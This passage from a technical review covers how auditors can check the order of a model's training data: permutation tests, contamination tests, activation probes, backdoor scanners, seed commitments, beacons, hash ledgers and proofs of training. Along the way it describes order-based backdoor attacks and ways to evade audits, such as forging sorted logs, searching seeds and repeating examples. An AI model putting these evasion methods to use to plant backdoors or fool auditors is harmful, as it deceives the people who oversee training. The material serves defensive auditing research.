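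The reference is an independently trained model, and subtracting its result removes much of the variation caused by some texts being easier to predict than others. The test statistic is Spearman's rank correlation between each text's score and its position in training, similar to the position correlation for batches. If the trainer shuffled at random and the tested model has no connection with that run, the correlation will be close to 0, again with a standard deviation of 1/√(n−1), where n is now the number of texts. The p-value is the probability that an unconnected model would produce a correlation at least as high as the one observed.

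The correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. The table gives results for Pythia and OLMo models, whose training order is public.

| Model tested | Order tested | Text used | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Its own | 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens | 10⁻²³ |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | Its own | The same amount | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴² |
| Pythia, 12 billion | Its own | The same amount | 10⁻¹⁸⁴ |
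| Llama 3, 8 billion | Pythia's | The same amount | 0.23 |
| OLMo, 7 billion, after 544 billion further tokens | Its first epoch | 64 million tokens | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| OLMo-1.7, 7 billion, after 2.3 trillion further tokens | Its first epoch | 256 million tokens | Below 10⁻⁴ |

The paper's main text gives the Pythia sample as 100,000 tokens, while the appendix gives 100,000 sequences, or 6.4 million tokens. Only the larger figure fits the results. A correlation of 0.1 across the roughly 1,600 sequences in 100,000 tokens would give a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁵.

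The choice of reference model strongly affects the result. In a separate comparison with 20 million tokens, testing a Pythia model gave a p-value of 0.21 without a reference, 0.008 with Llama 3 as the reference, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with a Pythia model of the same size trained on nearly the same data in another order.

The trace usually survived fine-tuning. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. Three of the models that largely escaped detection had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, with losses of 4.5 to 5.6 versus about 3 for the original.

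The auditor doesn't need the model's parameters, or even its exact probabilities. When OLMo generated one next token for each of 3 million samples, checking whether those tokens matched the training text gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Scoring a million sequences of 64 tokens with a 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about 75 minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

Kuditipudi and colleagues also looked for traces of the training order in text that a model had written. Their first method counts phrases that the text shares with different parts of the training data, and it needed millions of tokens to give a clear result. The second repeats the last part of training on reshuffled data, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. For small models trained on children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training gave p-values below 0.001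 from 320 tokens. The original and retrained models had seen the same data, so the difference must have come from the order alone.

### Checking a claimed order

An auditor could use the first test to check a log:

1. Draw a random sample of training texts from the log, with their recorded positions.
2. Score each text with the finished model and a reference model.
3. Calculate the correlation between score and recorded position.
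4. Shuffle the recorded positions many times, recalculate the correlation each time, and count how often it is at least as high as the real one.

If k of m shuffles give a correlation at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1). A small p-value supports the log, because a random order invented without consulting the model would have a p-value below 0.001 only about once in a thousand attempts.

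The test has already exposed one wrong record. For the deduplicated Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, it gave a p-value of 0.91 for the documented order and 10⁻⁶⁰ for the order of the data with duplicates. The earlier attempt to reproduce the model's training had also suggested that the record was wrong, but with much weaker evidence. The mismatch came from a labelling error rather than an attack, and both the data and their order differed from the documentation.

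A large p-value is evidence against a log only if an accurate log would normally produce a small one. With 100,000 texts, a correlation of 0.01 is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, but a correlation of 0.001 is only 0.3. Detecting the weaker correlation at five standard deviations would take 25 million texts. The auditor should first try the test on a similar model whose training order is known.

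The test might expose the attack by Shumailov and colleagues if the log comes from the bypassed sampler. From the second epoch on, such a log would be unrelated to the model, so the expected correlation would be missing. This is an inference from how the attack works. Nobody appears to have tried the test on any order attack, and Kuditipudi and colleagues used only language models.

The test would miss small changes. If an attacker fully shuffled the batches within each hundredth of a run while the log showed the planned order, the logged positions would still correlate with the real ones at 0.9999, so the test result would barely change. Swapping a few neighbouring batches, or inserting five chosen ones to create a backdoor, would make even less difference.

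Training for many epochs also makes the order harder to detect. Kuditipudi and colleagues trained a small model for ten epochs, reshuffling the data each time. They could generally detect the orders of the last four or five epochs from the finished model, but earlier ones only sometimes. The image models in the reordering experiments trained for at least 100 epochs, on only 50,000 pictures. With so few pictures, even a correlation of 0.01 would be just 2.2 standard deviations from zero.

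Someone who writes a false log after training can also cheat the test by scoring all the examples with the finished model and moving those with high scores slightly later in the log. A correlation of 0.05 requires so little sorting that the order would still look random in most other respects. The test is therefore convincing only if nobody could change the log once the model was finished.

The p-value is also valid only if the trainer shuffled the data. If the log runs from easy to hard examples, likelihood will fall with position in almost any model, even one that never trained on the data. Randomness tests on the log would reveal such sorting more directly. As with replay, a truthful log of a carefully selected shuffle would pass.

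### The order of examples within a benchmark

An earlier permutation test looks for a different kind of order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model has trained on a benchmark, a public set of test questions. Public copies usually list the questions in one fixed order. The test joins the questions into one text and checks whether the model gives the published order a higher probability than shuffled versions. If the questions are exchangeable, a model that never saw the file should not systematically give the published order a higher probability.

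With 100 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below about 0.01. A second version divides the benchmark into shards of neighbouring questions, compares the published order with the average of the shuffled orders in each shard, and applies a t-test to the differences. Oren and colleagues tried both versions on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, after planting ten benchmarks in its training data. The sharded test gave p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower for every benchmark that appeared at least ten times, and p-values from 0.16 to 0.48 for the three that appeared once. Detection became reliable when a benchmark appeared around four times.

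*Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) later applied the test to multilingual benchmarks, and *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) used the sharded version to screen 14 language models on four benchmarks. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) extended it to models that also process images, with 10,000 shuffles per test. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) studied the limits of detection by continuing to train matched copies of a model on the same background data in the same order, varying only their exposure to the benchmark.

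None of these tests can check a batch log, because they detect the order of questions inside a text, which stays the same if the whole text moves to another training step. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that exchangeability is exact only when someone randomised the items before training, and otherwise depends on how well the compared sets match. An honest shuffle of the training data provides that randomisation, which gives a batch log one advantage over a benchmark.

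### Recency in a model's activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, can also contain information about the order of its training data. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of questions about famous people, one set after another. They replaced each name with a random string so that the model could not rely on earlier knowledge. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell from the activations whether the model had learned about a person from the first set or the last. The probe was right more than 90% of the time for people who were not in its own training data, compared with 50% for guessing.

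The probe's accuracy fell to 50% in all three sanity checks: when the model trained on the six sets mixed from the start, when it wasn't trained on them, and when the probe's labels were shuffled. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also balanced the early and late examples on six statistics of the activations, then separately on seven measures related to the model's confidence. For most positions in the text, balancing reduced accuracy no more than using a random sample of the same size did.

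The signal depends on more than when the model saw the data. Training on one stage for 15 epochs instead of five made its data look more recent. After 30 further epochs on all six sets mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell only to about 63%, even though the model had by then seen all the data equally recently.

Probes were much less accurate for individual training examples. In another experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. Probes identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time, and this signal disappeared after mixed training.

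A shuffle that hasn't been tampered with spreads each subject across the whole run, so it creates no stages for a probe to find. The method might help if an attacker had postponed all the data about one group of people until the end, but the auditor would still need examples from known stages to train the probe. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest a possible way around this. They found that the direction separating the last two stages also put the earlier ones in the right order, so an auditor could perhaps fine-tune the model on new data in a known order and use the resulting direction to examine older data. They leave this for future work.

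### Scanning the model for a backdoor

An auditor can also look for the harm itself. Neural Cleanse, a widely studied scanner, searches for the smallest change to pictures that makes a model assign them to each class. It flags the model if one class needs an unusually small change.

That assumption suits a small patch in the corner of a picture. The triggers used by Shumailov and colleagues affected 30% of the image, and one spanned all of it, so the change might not look unusually small. The order attack's backdoor was also less consistent, working 91% of the time at best, compared with 99.7% for an ordinary backdoor made by training on pictures with the trigger and false labels.

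Shumailov and colleagues did not run a scanner on their models, and nobody else appears to have tested one on an order backdoor. Jia and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on ordinary backdoors and found that an attacker could evade it by lowering the learning rate on the poisoned data. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that their experiments and assumptions about the attacker were inconsistent, so a defence's success against one attack is weak evidence that it would work against another.

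Some other defences look for suspicious examples in the training set. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) showed that a defender cannot distinguish backdoors from natural features of the data without assuming something about the data's structure. The paper's method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. This assumption fails for an order backdoor, because none of the training pictures contains the trigger.

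A scanner can also find a trigger that nobody planted. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse reconstructed a pattern that made a CIFAR-10 model classify images as airplanes, but the pattern simply resembled an airplane.

Even if an auditor finds a real backdoor in the model, it could have come from false labels, altered pictures or direct changes to the parameters. To trace it to the order of the training data, the auditor would need a record of the data that reached the model, or would need to replay the training.

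## How can the order be fixed in advance so that a departure shows?

Replay can't show that the recorded order was chosen innocently, so ruling out manipulation requires fixing the order before training. The trainer can publish a fingerprint of the data, which a public rule then combines with a random number to produce exactly one correct order. Any other order is a departure, even if it looks random.

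### Deriving the order from the data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, designed such a rule for a developer who must convince an outside verifier, such as a regulator, that a model trained on the declared data. It works as follows:

1. The developer hashes every training example, joins the hashes together, adds a 32-bit number of the developer's own choice, and hashes the result. This last hash is the seed.
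2. Public pseudorandom generators turn the seed into the model's initial parameters and the order of the examples. The developer keeps the last examples in this order out of training, to serve as validation data.
3. The developer trains in this order and saves a checkpoint at the end of each segment, for instance every 1,000 steps.
4. The verifier receives the data, the settings and the checkpoints, recomputes the seed, and checks the initial parameters against it.
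5. The verifier runs cheap tests on every segment, then retrains the suspicious ones and a few random ones, with a tolerance for replay noise.

Changing one character in one example changes the seed and therefore the whole order. This makes forging a log much harder, because a forger needs examples whose gradients suit the parameters at a particular step, but has to fix all the data before knowing what the parameters will be when each example is used. The attack by Shumailov and colleagues faces the same difficulty, because it re-ranks the data during training and would have to depart from the committed order to use that ranking. Choi and colleagues list reordering among the attacks that their rule should prevent, but they did not run a reordering attack.

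The rule fixes the sequence of examples but not the boundaries between batches, so a change of batch size like Marin's would leave the committed order intact. The rule doesn't work for reinforcement learning or other training whose data don't exist beforehand.

### The memorisation check

The cheap tests in step 5 rely on the stronger trace that recent examples leave in a model. For an example d and a checkpoint W,

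memorisation(d, W) = average validation loss under W − loss on d under W.

The verifier measures how much this value rises from the checkpoint before a segment to the one after it. The rise should be larger for examples used in that segment than for other training examples.

To test the order, the verifier finds the median rise in a random sample of all the training data, then counts how many of the segment's supposed examples exceed it. If the log is wrong, each example has a 50% chance of exceeding it. If 60% do, the p-value is about 0.03 with 100 examples and about 10⁻¹⁰ with 1,000.

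Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters on 8.8 billion tokens, saving 18 checkpoints over 18,000 steps. On average, memorisation of a segment's text peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it, then gradually declined. This pattern appeared for the real training order but not for a different random order. It was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion parameters than in one with 70 million. Late in the smaller model's training, when the learning rate was low, the memorisation values for recent training text and validation text largely overlapped.

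Testing 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. The verifier computes four sets of losses, each on 1% of the examples, and computing a loss takes about a third as much work as a training update, so the total is 4 × 1% × 1/3. Retraining any segments adds to this.

The researchers also added undeclared text to a single segment, either 50% more from the same source or 5% more from GitHub. The memorisation check missed both additions, because the verifier can't test examples it doesn't know about. But the parameters moved unusually far during the altered segment, and retraining that segment gave a different result. The paper warns that the method would miss small additions and can't yet spot backdoors. Five chosen batches would make up 0.5% of a segment of 1,000 steps, a tenth of the smallest addition in this experiment.

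Another weakness of the memorisation check is that it can show which segment an example belonged to, but not where in the segment the model saw it. Each GPT-2 segment held about 480,000 sequences of text. An attacker could sort all the sequences within a segment from easy to hard and still pass the order test. Retraining the segment in the committed order could reveal the sorting. The test also works only if the developer has at least two checkpoints within an epoch. Choi and colleagues add that image models, which train for many epochs on less data, may need a different version of the test.

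### How many attempts does the developer get?

The developer chooses a 32-bit number so that they can run several experiments on the same data. This also lets them search 4.3 billion seeds for an order they want, and an order selected this way will usually pass tests of randomness. After trying every seed, the developer can add one harmless example, or list the same examples in a different sequence, and search again.

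Such a search can achieve more when the dataset is smaller. Choi and colleagues extend their rule to data that arrive in stages, with a new seed for each stage, but only if each stage is too large for anyone to find a particular order by trial and error. Twelve examples have about 479 million possible orders, so 4.3 billion seeds would produce nearly all of them. In a stage of 1,000 examples, three chosen examples fill the first three places in about one of every 166 million orders, so the search would find about 26 seeds that put them there. With 50,000 examples, the chance of finding even one such seed would be about 0.02%.

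A developer can look for a seed that produces a particular pattern in the order just by shuffling the data with different seeds. To find the seed that gives the most biased model, the developer would normally have to train a model for each seed, which is feasible for a small credit scorer but not for a large language model.

The verifier can stop the search by revealing a random number only after the developer has published the fingerprint of the data, the developer's own number and the training settings. The seed is the hash of all four together, so the developer gets a single draw, even in a stage of twelve examples.

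But a verifier who can choose that number after seeing the data could run the same search. To prevent this, the verifier can publish a hash of the number at the start and reveal the number once the developer has committed. Neither can then steer the result alone, but either can still abandon a draw they dislike.

### Public randomness

A randomness beacon, a public service that releases new random values on a schedule, removes the need to trust the verifier's number. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a proposal to use the beacon run by the US standards institute NIST, which releases 512 bits every minute. Users can combine several beacons bit by bit, and the result is random as long as at least one of them is.

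Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, use a beacon that a network of organisations runs jointly and that produces a new value every three seconds. Nobody can predict a value unless enough of the operators collude. The paper's protocol, NoCherry, selects audit samples rather than training orders, but it has to prevent the same kind of cheating. The data holder first registers a fingerprint of the data with several independent servers, and a beacon value generated afterwards determines the sample.

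Their calculations show that repeated attempts make the holder much more likely to escape detection. Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the auditor inspects 100. The probability that the auditor inspects none of the bad items is 0.35, but it rises to 0.88 if the holder can secretly register the data five times and present only the best draw.

NoCherry therefore requires the auditor and the holder to agree on a name for the audit beforehand, and each server accepts only one commitment under that name. After the sample is drawn, the auditor asks the servers directly which commitment they registered, so a holder who dislikes the sample can't discard it unnoticed by claiming that the connection failed. This protection holds as long as at least one of the required servers is honest. Committing to 100,000 items takes only 0.2 seconds.

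A training run could use the same procedure, with the run's name in place of the audit's. The rule would also have to cover restarts. A team that restarts six times after loss spikes, with a new seed each time, has drawn seven orders, counting the original. It could keep to the committed order after each restart, or register every new draw and the reason for it.

The table compares a beacon with other ways to supply the seed.

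| Source of the seed | What it prevents | Who could still choose the order |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer's own choice, fed to a cryptographic generator | Predicting later shuffles from earlier ones | The trainer |
| Hash of the data and the trainer's number | Composing an order freely | A trainer who tries many numbers or slightly different datasets |
| Beacon value released after the commitment | Choosing or predicting the order | A trainer who makes several secret commitments; colluding beacon operators |
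| Separate process that hands out index numbers step by step | Choice of the order by the training code, or advance knowledge of it | Whoever runs the separate process |

A cryptographic generator doesn't help if an attacker picks its seed, because it will produce the shuffle the attacker chose. Ordinary generators are weaker still. Dahiya and colleagues note that PyTorch's generator is based on a cipher that its designers deliberately weakened for speed. They add that an attacker could alter random numbers as they move between parts of a computer. If the seed is public, anyone can recompute the intended shuffle on another machine and see whether the actual order differs from it.

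With a public seed, an attacker on the storage server knows the whole order as soon as training begins and can plan substitutions. A separate process can avoid this by keeping the seed secret until the run ends, then publishing it for checking. To stop its operator from choosing a convenient seed, the operator should commit to a secret number beforehand and combine it with a later beacon value.

A beacon can still produce a harmful order by bad luck. It only ensures that nobody picked that order.

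### From the right order to the right batches

None of these sources stops an attacker below the sampler from delivering other examples than the committed order requires.

Because the correct order is known in advance, trusted code can catch a departure from it immediately. The code compares the hash of each arriving batch with the expected hash. If they differ, it stops the program before the update, so the mismatch is not left for an auditor to find months later.

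The check should take little time. At 500 megabytes per second, a processor can hash a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images, about 98 kilobytes, in 0.2 milliseconds. A language-model batch of 8,192 sequences, each with 4,096 tokens of 4 bytes, would take about 0.27 seconds, and the many machines in such a run could share the work.

The trainer also needs a record that nobody can rewrite later. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger with an entry for each training step or chosen checkpoint, containing the identifiers of the documents in the batch, the validation results and a fingerprint of the updated parameters. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

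h(t) = SHA-256(h(t−1), entry(t)).

Altering entry 500 would change every later hash, including the final one. According to the paper, the ledger does not prove that the training steps were correct. As with an index log, the entries would also need to include hashes of the delivered text to reveal a substitution by the storage server.

A developer could also invent the whole chain after training. To prevent this, the trainer can send the latest hash to independent servers at regular intervals during the run, and the servers can sign it with the time of arrival. The signatures show that the entry existed by that time, but not that it is true.

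Hardware attestation helps with that last question. Some processors can sign a statement about which program is running inside a protected enclave. If the attested program hashes each batch, compares it with the committed order and applies the update itself, the machine's operator can't secretly substitute a program that falsifies the log. This protection depends on the security of the processor and on the program's code. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that enclaves alone can't settle disputes about which data a model used, and they combine enclaves with cryptographic proofs.

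An enclave doesn't control when the operating system runs its threads, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues exploited this in asynchronous training. The attested program should therefore apply updates in a fixed sequence and wait for any that are late. Even an example that is delivered correctly may not contribute to the model. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) shows that when several parties train a model jointly under a protocol that assumes they all follow the rules, one of them can cancel an example's effect without changing the data or the order.

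### Cryptographic proofs of training

A proof of training covers the calculation as well as the inputs. It usually takes the form of a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer convince others that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data in it. In the definition in *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024), the proof establishes that

M = T(D, J),

where T is the public training algorithm, D the dataset, J the randomness used in training and M the model. It also establishes that D, J and M match commitments that the developer has made. The shuffle is part of J. The definition requires the developer to commit to J, but not to obtain it from anyone else, so a valid proof is compatible with a carefully selected seed.

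ZKAudit, a system described in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024), prevents the trainer from choosing the training order. The trainer commits to each example and publishes the commitments in sorted order, so the data can't be listed any other way. A public source of timestamped randomness then determines the training order, and the trainer proves each update in turn. According to the paper, this protects against ordering attacks but not against poisoned data.

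It also mentions that a hash function could replace the public randomness. If the hash covered only material the trainer chose, the trainer could change one example and try again, as with the rule by Choi and colleagues.

The main obstacle is the cost of producing the proofs. Checking them is fast.

| System | Calculation | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Training on one picture with MobileNet v2, a compact image network | 47.5 to 328.3 seconds, depending on numerical precision | About 10 milliseconds |
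| Akgül and colleagues | One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds | Under 200 milliseconds for the final proof |

At 47.5 seconds per picture, one epoch of 50,000 pictures would take about 27 days on a single machine. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say an audit can cost as little as $108 in total for an image classifier and $10 for a small recommender system. Their system can reduce the work by leaving some layers frozen.

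The figures from Akgül and colleagues are for a method that adjusts only a small set of parameters added to a language model. Proving a thousand training steps with this method, one after another, would take 4.7 to 8.7 hours. Each of the 18,000 steps in the GPT-2 run used 240 times as many tokens and updated the whole model. The proof system also replaces some operations with simpler approximations, which raised perplexity by 2% to 3%.

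*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model because it runs for a long time, each step depends on the state left by the one before, and the whole calculation is orders of magnitude more complex. For now, replaying selected segments of the training run is the more practical check for a large model.

### A valid proof of training on chosen data

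Even a flawless proof shows only that the training followed from its inputs. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) exploited this with a method they call data forging. They imagine an insurer that wants to deny most claims but must pass an accuracy audit. The insurer knows the audit's test cases in advance, so it puts them into the training set with the correct answers and adds near-copies of each, labelled "deny". A decision tree trained honestly on this set classifies every test case correctly and almost every other claim as "deny".

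In one of the paper's attacks, a model passed with over 99% accuracy on the audit data but scored less than 30% on new data from the same source. A proof of correct training would have been valid, because the training was done correctly. Luck and colleagues judged six of nine published certification schemes at least partly vulnerable to data forging.

Their remedy for accuracy audits resembles using a beacon. The provider commits to the finished model before the auditor draws fresh test cases. With 10,000 cases, a model whose true error rate is more than four percentage points above the limit would pass less than once in 1,000 audits.

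The remedy does not work for proofs of training, because the provider has to supply the training data. For example, one scheme proves that training followed a procedure designed to protect the privacy of each person in the data. A provider can weaken that protection by entering the same person's record many times, and the proof remains valid.

A similar weakness affects training order if the developer controls J. The developer can search for a harmful shuffle, train in exactly that order and prove every step. But order is easier to protect than data, because a beacon can supply the order once the developer has committed to its training examples, while no outsider can supply the private examples themselves.

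The size of the damage in the experiments by Luck and colleagues does not show how much damage an order attack could do. Most of the experiments used decision trees, which consider the whole training set at once, so the order of the examples matters little or not at all. The forger could also invent examples and labels, while an order attacker has to use genuine ones.

Fixing the order doesn't protect against forged data, since the insurer's near-copies would have the same effect under any shuffle. A developer could also achieve much the same result as replacing batches by listing certain genuine examples a hundred times in the committed dataset. Every batch hash would still match, and every entry would appear exactly once per epoch. The verifier should look for repeated examples before accepting the commitment. Plain hashes reveal exact copies, but the verifier must compare the examples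 themselves to find near-copies, or exact copies if the commitment mixes a different random value into each hash.
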